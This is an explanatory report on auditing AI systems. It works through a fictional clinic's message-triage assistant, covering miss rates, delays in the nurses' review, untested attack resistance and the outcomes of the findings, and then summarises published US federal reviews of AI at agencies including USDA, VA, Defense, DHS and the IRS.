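Before the launch, nurses sorted messages by hand. They had marked 12 of the same 300 messages as routine, or 4%, which would be 32 a month. The assistant seems to have halved the misses, but the difference could be due to chance. The assistant missed four messages that the nurses caught, the nurses missed ten that the assistant caught, and both missed another two. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four to ten would occur about 18% of the time, as it would with 14 coin tosses. The auditor can report that the assistant is probably better than the old process, but the test does not prove it.

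Even a proven improvement wouldn't be enough, because the old process may have been poor and some of the remaining harm may be easy to prevent. The UK Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 03.OME DCOP 105* (2026) sets a stricter standard for munitions, under which risks should be "As Low As is Reasonably Practicable (ALARP) and Tolerable". A US clinic doesn't have to follow this, but its auditor can use both tests.

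To see what is reasonably practicable, the auditor asks the clinic to rerun the test with a lower threshold for marking a message as urgent. The assistant now catches four of the six urgent messages it missed, but it also marks 3% of the routine messages as urgent. Each month, it would catch about 11 more urgent messages and raise 1,176 more false alarms, which would take nurses about 39 hours at two minutes each. The change looks worthwhile for a clinic of this size, and nobody there had considered it.

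The clinic's limit of six defines what is tolerable. Whether the clinic stays within it depends on how well the nurses' review works.

### Can the clinic cope with an attack or an outage?

The vendor supplies a report of an attack test on version 4.1 of the assistant, but the clinic runs version 4.3. The vendor can't say whether the changes affect the result. The auditor wants to run a new test, but the contract forbids customers from attacking the service, and the vendor doesn't grant an exception before the audit ends.

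If the assistant fails, nurses are supposed to go back to sorting by hand within 30 minutes. They have never tried it.

### Does the nurses' review catch the misses?

According to logs for 60 consecutive days, the nurses missed their 24-hour limit on nine of those days, or 15%. The count covers every day in that period, so it has no sampling error, but it can't be used to judge how the nurses did in the rest of the year. GAO's *Report Content*, the Yellow Book's chapter on writing up an audit, tells auditors to limit their conclusions when they can't project their results.

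If the assistant's misses are spread evenly over the days, 15% of them fall on days when the review is late. That is 2.4 messages a month, with a range of about 0.9 to 5.1. The whole range is below six, so an auditor who stopped here would report that the clinic is within its limit.

But the two failures may be connected. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* tells auditors to weigh deficiencies individually and together, and to consider the correlation among them. The auditor looks up the dates and finds that all nine late days were Mondays. Patients save up problems over the weekend, so the clinic gets far more messages than usual. Many are long and mix several complaints, and the assistant is worse at sorting those.

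During the 60 days, the nurses found 32 urgent messages in the routine queue, about as many as the test predicted. Half of them had arrived on the nine late Mondays, and all 16 of those had waited more than 24 hours. That is eight a month, which is over the limit.

| Share of the assistant's misses that arrive on late days | Urgent messages a month that wait over 24 hours | Range from the 300-message test |
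|---|---|---|
| 15% (no connection) | 2.4 | 0.9 to 5.1 |
| 50% (as in the logs) | 8 | 3 to 17 |
| 100% (always together) | 16 | 6 to 34 |

The range in the middle row includes six, but the auditor can count directly from the logs and doesn't need to rely on the test. The true number may be higher, since the nurses could also have overlooked some urgent messages. The verdict on harm therefore changes from "met" to "not met", although the assistant's miss rate and the number of late days have not changed.

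Mondays are also a problem for the backup plan. Nurses who can't read the routine queue within 24 hours on a Monday are unlikely to keep up if the assistant fails and they have to find the urgent messages by hand.

### Four possible outcomes

The auditor gives each requirement one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | When to use it | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Good evidence shows that the clinic satisfies the whole requirement | It compared the assistant with the old process, as OMB requires |
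| Partly met | Good evidence shows that it satisfies some parts and fails others | Nurses review the routine queue on time, except on Mondays |
| Not met | Good evidence shows that it fails the requirement | More than six urgent messages a month wait for over 24 hours |
| Unable to conclude | The evidence is too weak to support any other outcome | Whether version 4.3 resists attacks |

The auditor should use "partly met" for a mixed result they are sure of, not as a fallback when the evidence is unclear. If the auditor called the assistant's resistance to attack "partly met", readers would assume that someone had tested version 4.3 and found it fairly good.

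*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), written for NIST, uses only two outcomes, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The second can mean that the assessor found a problem or couldn't get enough information. This gives organisations a good reason to keep records, but the two situations need different remedies. A clinic whose assistant fails an attack test has to fix the assistant or limit what it can do, while a clinic that has no test results has to get its assistant tested.

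"Unable to conclude" is a respectable result. In its *Independent Auditor's Report* for fiscal year 2025, for example, GAO gave no opinion on the US government's main consolidated financial statements because it could not obtain sufficient evidence.

The auditor still has to report the missing evidence as a finding. Otherwise, a clinic that tests nothing would get a cleaner report than one that tests its assistant and finds a weakness. This clinic's security policy requires an attack test of every new version, so the auditor can report both that the clinic has not met its duty to test and that, without the test, the auditor cannot determine whether the assistant resists attacks.

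### The findings

GAO wants recommendations to address the cause of a problem. It considers them effective when they go to someone with the authority to act and are specific, feasible, cost-effective and measurable. A recommendation such as "The clinic should improve its monitoring" would fail most of these tests. The auditor writes four findings, each with the usual four elements, a recommendation and the evidence needed to close the finding.

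**Finding 1. Urgent messages wait too long (harm: not met)**

- **Criterion:** The impact assessment allows at most six urgent messages a month to wait unread for over 24 hours.
- **Condition:** Sixteen did so in two months, or eight a month.
- **Cause:** The clinic never considered a lower threshold. It also assumed that the assistant's misses had nothing to do with the nurses' delays.
- **Effect:** Patients who need care quickly wait more than a day for it. Three of the 16 went to an emergency department before anyone replied.
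- **Recommendation:** The medical director should lower the threshold, or record why the extra false alarms would do more harm.
- **Evidence to close it:** A test on 300 urgent messages that the clinic did not use to choose the threshold, and three monthly counts of six or fewer.

**Finding 2. Nobody has attacked the current version (resilience: duty to test not met, resistance unable to conclude)**

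- **Criterion:** The clinic's security policy requires an attack test of each new version before use.
- **Condition:** The only test covers version 4.1, and the clinic runs 4.3.
- **Cause:** The contract doesn't require the vendor to repeat the test after an update.
- **Effect:** The clinic doesn't know how easily someone could flood the urgent queue with disguised routine messages and delay real emergencies.
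- **Recommendation:** The contracting officer should obtain a test of the current version and add a duty to retest to the contract.
- **Evidence to close it:** A report that names the version in use, the attackers' methods and number of attempts, and a pass mark set beforehand.

**Finding 3. The switch to manual sorting is untested (resilience: not met)**

- **Criterion:** The continuity plan requires a yearly exercise in which nurses start sorting by hand within 30 minutes.
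- **Condition:** The clinic has held no exercise in the two years since the launch.
- **Cause:** The plan doesn't say who should organise one.
- **Effect:** A day's outage could leave about 27 urgent messages in an unsorted inbox.
- **Recommendation:** The operations manager should run an exercise on a quiet day and then another on a Monday.
- **Evidence to close it:** The times from both exercises, a count of messages received and read, and proof that staff fixed any problems.

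**Finding 4. The nurses' review is late on Mondays (safeguards: partly met)**

- **Criterion:** The clinic's procedure requires nurses to read every routine message within 24 hours.
- **Condition:** They missed the limit on nine of 60 days, all Mondays.
- **Cause:** The clinic has the same number of nurses on Mondays as on other weekdays, although it receives nearly twice as many messages.
- **Effect:** The review is late on the days when the assistant misses the most urgent messages.
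- **Recommendation:** The nursing manager should move some working hours to Mondays from quieter days.
- **Evidence to close it:** Logs for 26 Mondays without a late review. That would put the 95% upper limit on the share of late Mondays at about 11%.

Findings 1 and 4 share some evidence, but they have different causes and need different people to act. If the clinic only added nurses on Mondays, the assistant would still miss more urgent messages than it has to. If the clinic only lowered the threshold, the review would still be late, and the nurses would have more false alarms on their busiest day.

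### Which problems are material?

A problem is **material** if it could reasonably change the decision of someone who relies on the audit. The Yellow Book uses the word "significant" for performance audits. According to GAO, the significance of a deficiency depends on how large its impact is, how likely that impact is, and the nature of the deficiency, including whether it involves fraud.

The 16 urgent messages the assistant misses each month are only 0.04% of all messages. The error is material because any one of those messages could come from someone who is dying, even though an error that small would often be immaterial in a set of accounts.

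Some organisations build this into their scoring. A risk matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* scores clinical risks from 1 to 5 by likelihood and consequence. A catastrophic consequence scores 3 even when its likelihood is "very low" (negligible or nearly so), while a minor consequence scores 3 only if it is certain or almost certain. This keeps rare catastrophes from ranking below frequent minor problems.

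The clinic's limit is also too long for some severe cases. One of the six messages the assistant missed in the test described a stroke. A nurse who reads that message after 23 hours is within the limit, but stroke treatment has to start within hours, so the problem would remain even if the nurses stopped missing Mondays. One case in 300 is too few for a useful estimate of how often this happens, but it is enough to make the problem material. The auditor should add it to the first finding and recommend a separate rule that moves messages with stroke symptoms to the urgent queue at once.

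Suppose the auditor also finds that three nurses forgot to sign their training forms, although the records show that all three passed the course. The missing signatures are unlikely to change anyone's decision about the assistant. The auditor can mention them in a letter to the clinic's managers and leave them out of the overall verdict.

### Why the results should not be averaged

A manager might ask for a single score, with "met" counting as 100, "partly met" as 50 and "not met" as 0. A clinic that met the requirements on harm, partly met those on safeguards and did not meet those on resilience would score 50, as would a clinic that partly met all three. The first clinic might have no way to continue after an outage, while the second might have a few small gaps in each area. The manager could not tell from the average which clinic needs help first.

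An average also lets a good result make up for a bad one. GAO doesn't allow this when auditors judge an organisation's internal controls. The Yellow Book divides these controls into five components, and if one is ineffective, the whole system can't be effective.

"Unable to conclude" has no obvious score either. If the auditor leaves it out, a clinic that scored 100 and 50 on the other two questions averages 75. If the clinic then pays for a test and the assistant fails it, the average drops to 50. If the auditor counts "unable to conclude" as 0, the clinic gets the same score whether the assistant failed the test or nobody ran one.

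It is better to report the result for each question and give an overall verdict no better than the worst material result. For this clinic, the overall verdict is "not met". The rule would be too harsh if every unsigned form counted, so the auditor has to first decide what is material.

Even with a finding of "not met", the safest course for the next few weeks may be to keep the assistant running with extra nurses on Mondays. Sorting by hand probably missed more urgent messages than the assistant does, and nobody knows whether the nurses could go back to it safely. But the late reviews could mean that the clinic lacks the "suitable" human oversight OMB requires for high-impact AI. If so, it must safely discontinue the assistant unless it has a waiver. OMB also requires agencies to have a plan for stopping high-impact AI that performs poorly, which is another reason to hold the manual exercise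 soon.

### Who may accept the remaining risk?

Some risk will remain after the clinic acts on every recommendation. With the lower threshold, the assistant still missed two of the 300 test messages, a rate that would mean about five missed messages a month. An official has to decide whether this **residual risk** is acceptable and sign the decision.

The vendor can't accept the risk on the clinic's behalf. In England, separate standards cover the companies that make health software and the organisations that use it, so each has its own clinical risks to manage. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that focus groups wanted to keep these standards mandatory, but found that they lacked requirements for governing AI.

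The auditor can't accept the risk either. The State Internal Audit Advisory Board's *Lesson 13*, a review course for government auditors in Illinois, sets out the international standard for internal auditors. If the head of internal audit thinks managers have accepted too much risk, he or she raises it with senior management, and then with the board if senior management doesn't resolve it. The auditor isn't responsible for resolving the risk, but should keep a record of the risk, the reason for concern, the managers' reason for not acting, who accepted the risk, and the date of the discussion.

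Rules differ on how senior the person accepting a risk should be. OMB tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose someone responsible for the outcome of the AI's work. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Volume 2 Element 4 Risk Assessments and Safety Cases* (2023) calls for a process for referring risks up the chain of command, including foreseeable risks to life. OMB's approach is faster and leaves the decision with people who know the work. The Ministry's approach makes it harder for a junior manager to accept a risk that someone senior could have removed.

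At the clinic, the medical director is the best choice to own the risk. The head of IT can change the assistant's threshold but not the nurses' hours, and the nursing manager can change the hours but not the threshold. The Monday problem involves both, so the risk should go to someone who can change both and is accountable for what happens to patients.

The medical director would be signing only to accept the remaining risk. A missing minimum practice would still need a waiver from the agency's chief AI officer, and a finding of "unable to conclude" would not become "met". The director may decide to keep using the assistant until the vendor completes the attack test, but should then record that the assistant's resistance to attack is unknown, set a date for the result, and state what the clinic will do if the test is late or the assistant fails it.

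## What published audits have found

The auditor of the fictional clinic reran the assistant's test and measured how long patients waited. Reviewers of real AI systems in US federal agencies have mostly relied on documents and interviews. Several of their reviews are inspections or evaluations, not Yellow Book audits, but they also compare what an agency did with what it was required to do.

### Agriculture: 73 uses without authorization

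In *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined whether the department's AI systems had the cybersecurity controls that federal standards require. Inspectors worked remotely from July 2025 to March 2026 and reported in May. They interviewed officials in the chief information officer's office, examined the department's 2024 AI inventory, and compared its policies and security controls with the rules.

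The inventory listed 82 use cases in operation. Of these, 73 (89%) went into use without an authorization to operate, and the department had not entered them in its database of security assessments. Two of the other nine lacked required documents in that database, so only seven of the 82 had both an authorization and the records to support it. A 2014 departmental regulation already required an authorization for every IT system. According to the inspectors, this happened because the department had prioritized putting AI into use over controlling it.

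The inspectors also chose eight use cases whose descriptions suggested a high impact, and asked for evidence that officials had considered whether they were high-impact. The chief information officer's office had not carried out or documented the required reviews. Because the inspectors didn't choose the eight at random, the result can't be used to estimate how often reviews were missing among the other 74. It also doesn't show that any of the eight is high-impact.

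The department compiles its inventory by asking the owners of AI systems to report them once a year. The inspectors could not verify that the list was complete or accurate, but they still marked the department as compliant with its duty to publish an inventory every year. An agency can therefore meet that requirement with an unverified list.

The inspectors wrote that the systems "could be vulnerable" but reported no breach. The methods they list do not include attacking a system, rehearsing an outage or counting wrong outputs. The finding is strong evidence that officials had not formally accepted the security risk of these systems, but much weaker evidence that the systems are insecure.

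The department agreed with all four recommendations. It promised a checklist for AI purchases by the end of June 2026 and a regulation on impact assessments by the end of September, so an auditor could already ask for both. The updated policies and a process for assessing AI before it joins the department's network are due by 31 December.

### Veterans Affairs: chat tools in the clinic

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets its staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how the department managed the use of these tools in patient care. Inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed officials, between October 2025 and February 2026.

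The department had no way to measure how much clinicians used the tools, so the inspectors looked at an application in which staff share prompts (the instructions they give to a chat tool). Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. The prompts show that staff had prepared the tools for clinical work, but not how often anyone used each one. People who share prompts may also not be typical.

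VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that transcribes a patient's visit and drafts the note. VA classed the scribe as high-impact and applied the corresponding safeguards. It did not class the chat tools this way, although most of the shared clinical prompts did a similar job. Officials compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text, such as an entry for a medical record.

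The weakest area was tracking harm. VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. But the reporting form had no category for AI, and the department couldn't tell which records AI had helped to write. Staff might also file an incident under what happened to the patient without mentioning the software. The search was so unlikely to detect harm that finding nothing is almost no evidence that the tools are safe.

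To illustrate the risk, VA OIG cited a published study of AI-written clinical documentation. The AI invented content at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of those errors were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The rate of major inventions was therefore about 0.7%. The AI also left out 3.5% of sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. The study used different software and prompts from VA's, and VA OIG did not measure the error rates of VA's own tools.

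Before the review was finished, a preliminary warning in January 2026 led VA to put patient safety staff on an AI committee and plan an AI category for its incident reports. VA later agreed with two of the three recommendations, agreed with the third "in principle", and set April 2027 as the target date for all three.

The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and documents. They checked its output against the originals and said this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. A doctor who carefully checks an AI-drafted note could make the same argument. Whether it is true depends on how carefully doctors check, which the inspectors did not test.

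### Defence: a survey of ten projects

Order 13960 excludes the Department of Defense, which has its own approach, Responsible AI. A 2021 memorandum defines its six tenets, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. In October 2026, GAO reported on how far the department had put the tenets into practice. It surveyed ten of the department's components (such as military services and defence agencies) in summer 2025, asking each about one AI use case. The cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

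EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

| Question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Do any requirements for this use case match the tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |

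The last row is easy to misread. The four teams that hadn't identified risks are a greater worry than those that had, because identifying risks is part of the job. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the projects were at an early stage. A missing monitoring plan matters less for a prototype than for a system in use.

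GAO warned that ten cases cannot show how common these gaps are. The department had counted 378 use cases by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%.

The answers are also weak evidence because officials were describing their own projects. An official has little reason to invent a gap, so "we don't know" is more credible than "yes, we will monitor it". An auditor would need monitoring plans and, later, logs to check the seven positive answers. The survey can't show how often a target recognition system picks the wrong target.

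GAO found plausible causes. The council that was supposed to discuss Responsible AI problems held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The department agreed to address both problems, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had not made the changes as of 22 October.

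### Homeland Security and the tax service

In January 2025, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security published an audit of whether the department had developed and applied policies for its AI. ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use* credits the department with appointing a chief AI officer and issuing guidance. But in a passage that Biometric Update quotes, the auditors found that the department had "limited evidence" that its AI use met federal requirements, because it had no formal process for validating the data it reported. A later Biometric Update article also criticised the department's reliance on AI vendors' self-assessments.

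The department has since expanded its use of AI in sensitive work. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) describes facial recognition services that help immigration investigators search for images online. Outsiders have little information about the safeguards on such tools, because the department did not publish an update to its inventory around the April deadline. Its October 2026 directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, which may also leave the next auditor with fewer criteria.

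The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has had more reviews, which began by trying to identify its AI projects. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) asked the IRS for a list of them for its report *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024). The first list, in July 2023, had 33 projects, and evaluators concluded that 16 of them weren't AI. A new list in February 2024 had 68, of which 30 were in use. The lists kept changing, partly because federal guidance changed, and the evaluators could not independently establish which projects belonged on them.

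The IRS's AI inventory had 126 active use cases by June 2025. In a performance audit published in March 2026, GAO checked the inventory's required fields and dates and looked for missing tools. More than a quarter of the entries had no information on the AI's expected benefit to the agency. Several AI tools that help build criminal cases were missing. A system for spotting possible insider threats was not added until June 2025, although work on it had begun in November 2022. The research group most involved with AI had also lost 63 employees who worked on it full- or part-time, while the IRS had more AI to track.

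The latest news suggests that the IRS is still behind in managing AI risks. In September, Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reported that the agency inconsistently tracks its checks of data quality in high-impact models.

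### The April 2026 deadline

Each inspector general oversees only one department or agency, but OMB's deadline of 3 April 2026 applied to every agency under its memorandum, so outsiders could compare them. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done about their high-impact AI and compared the replies with the published inventories.

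| Agency | Position soon after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said that its one high-impact use complied and that it had paused or ended any use that didn't |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Said that its one use had proper safeguards, but had not finished its monitoring protocols or the independent review |
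| State | Retired one use; gave no information about an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Ended no uses; published an inventory without risk levels |
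| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact uses |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Neither answered nor published an updated inventory |

The article describes only 15 agencies by name, so it doesn't give a compliance rate for all 28. Most of its evidence is also what the agencies reported about themselves. The reporters could show that NASA's statement didn't match its inventory, but they had no way to check whether the VA's 90 entries were true.

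Relabelling can be a correction rather than evasion. The Department of Energy's two uses were Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An office assistant that helps a physicist write emails probably never belonged in the high-impact category, whereas a similar product that drafts medical notes may well belong there. An auditor would have to re-perform each determination to tell which changes were corrections. The Small Business Administration's empty list already looks doubtful. In September, its inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

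The missing independent reviews are harder to excuse, because OMB's predecessor memorandum of March 2024 contained many of the same practices and agencies had about two years to prepare. The Department of Energy waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. But the department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it needed no waiver. Either the classification or the waiver seems to be a mistake, and a reviewer from outside the project would have had a good chance of noticing it.

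The VA's compliance entries were complete in April, but in June its inspector general reported that clinicians were using chat tools without the safeguards. The entries covered only uses classified as high-impact, and the chat tools were never on that list.

### What the reviewers tested

Taken together, the reviews answer one kind of question and leave another open.

| Review | What reviewers established | What they left untested |
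|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, 2026 | Whether officials had authorized each system | Whether an attacker could get in |
| Veterans Affairs, 2026 | Whether the department tracked risks from chat tools | How often their notes contain serious errors |
| Defence, 2026 | Whether project teams reported following the tenets | How the ten systems perform |
| Homeland Security, 2025 | Whether policies existed and evidence supported the department's reporting | How often its systems misidentify people |
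| IRS, 2024 and March 2026 | Whether the inventory was accurate | Whether its models select the right tax returns |

A May 2025 TIGTA review came closer to assessing results. It recommended that the IRS use the outcomes of tax examinations to monitor and refine the models that help choose which returns to examine. If examiners find no error in most of the returns a model selects, the model is wasting their time and burdening honest taxpayers. The IRS already records these outcomes, so this evidence costs little to collect. But it doesn't show which errors the model misses, because nobody examines the returns it passes over. The IRS would also need to examine a random sample of those.

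GAO's covert test of four chatbots did examine behaviour directly. But it concerned public platforms, and no agency's own system.

### Are these audits just paperwork?

Officials who resist this kind of oversight mainly object to delay. One AI leader at the VA told inspectors that the guidance was to "minimize unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight" and leave risk management to the lowest reasonable level. OMB's memorandum does direct agencies to remove needless requirements, but it also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, arguing that for national security, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

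Delaying a tool can do harm, but only if the tool is better than what it replaces. If it would prevent two injuries a year, for example, a six-month wait for a signature would lead to one more injury. An agency that hasn't tested a tool doesn't know whether it is better.

A more damaging criticism is that an agency can complete its files without protecting anyone. The Agriculture Department could obtain all 73 authorizations without making a single system harder to attack, if officials signed them without looking closely. Audits that count documents may also push agencies to put paperwork ahead of testing. An agency with two specialists might have them spend a month filling in forms for harmless tools instead of testing the dangerous one.

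Auditors can reply that they need the records before they can test anything properly. A test needs a pass mark, which should come from the impact assessment. Counting harm requires incident reports that mention AI, and choosing a fair sample of systems requires a complete inventory. Faulty inventories are widespread. In its first government-wide review, in December 2023, GAO recommended that fifteen agencies correct or complete theirs.

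An incomplete list of AI systems limits what auditors can conclude from their tests. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 AI systems but lists only 800. An auditor tests 59 of the listed systems, chosen at random, and all of them pass. With 95% confidence, at most about 5% of the listed systems, or 40, would fail. But all 200 unlisted systems could fail too, so the upper limit for the whole agency is about 240 systems, or 24%. Testing more of the listed systems could not bring that limit below 20%.

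This is a good argument against drawing conclusions about a whole agency from tests of a few systems, but auditors can still test any system they know about and can access. The VA's inspectors had 56 shared prompts for writing clinical notes. They could have run each one on ten invented patient visits and asked clinicians to check the 560 notes. At 15 minutes a note, the checking would have taken 140 hours. It would have shown whether the tools make serious mistakes with prompts that staff had prepared for real work, though it wouldn't have given an error rate for the whole department.

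Auditors may be unable to test a system if the vendor's contract doesn't allow it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect and apply lessons from earlier AI purchases. Including the right to test in contracts would be a sensible lesson to start with.

The auditors' argument is strongest for a first review, but the IRS has had at least four reviews in under two years, and most of them dealt with inventories, plans and records. Even if the IRS inventory still has gaps, reviewers know of more than enough systems to start testing some.

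### What evidence would settle the dispute

None of these reviews shows whether auditing AI makes it less harmful, because none measured harm before and after an audit. Incident reports would be a misleading measure because the VA is adding AI to its reporting system and teaching staff to recognise AI-related events, so the number of reports will probably rise from zero even if the tools become safer.

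A comparison at the Agriculture Department would be an inexpensive first step. Testers could attack the nine authorized use cases and the 73 others with the same methods and the same number of attempts, without knowing which were authorized. If the authorized ones resisted no better, that would support the critics. But nine is so few that even if all of them resisted, up to 28% of such systems could still fall to the same attack (the 95% upper confidence limit). The department may also have authorized its most important systems first and protected them better for other reasons, so a difference between the groups would not prove that authorization caused it.

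Random assignment solves that second problem. The VA plans new rules for its chat tools by April 2027 and could introduce them at hospitals in stages, in random order. One group of hospitals would carry on as before. A second would complete the impact assessments and other records. A third would do the same and also have auditors test the tools and report the errors they find. Clinicians would then check a random sample of notes from each group for serious errors, without knowing which group a note came from.

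The critics would be right about paperwork if the second group did no better than the first, and wrong if it did better, perhaps because writing an assessment makes staff notice problems. The third group would show what behavioural tests add. The study should also measure clinicians' time and check notes written without AI. If the rules drove staff back to a worse method, counting errors only in AI notes would miss the resulting harm.

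The main difficulty is the size of the study. Suppose 1% of notes contain a serious error and the new rules halve that rate. The study would need about 4,700 notes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two groups, and more in practice because notes from the same hospital tend to be similar. Checking three groups at five minutes a note would take at least 1,175 hours, which is a lot for one inspector general's office but not for a department that receives 180,000 safety reports a year.
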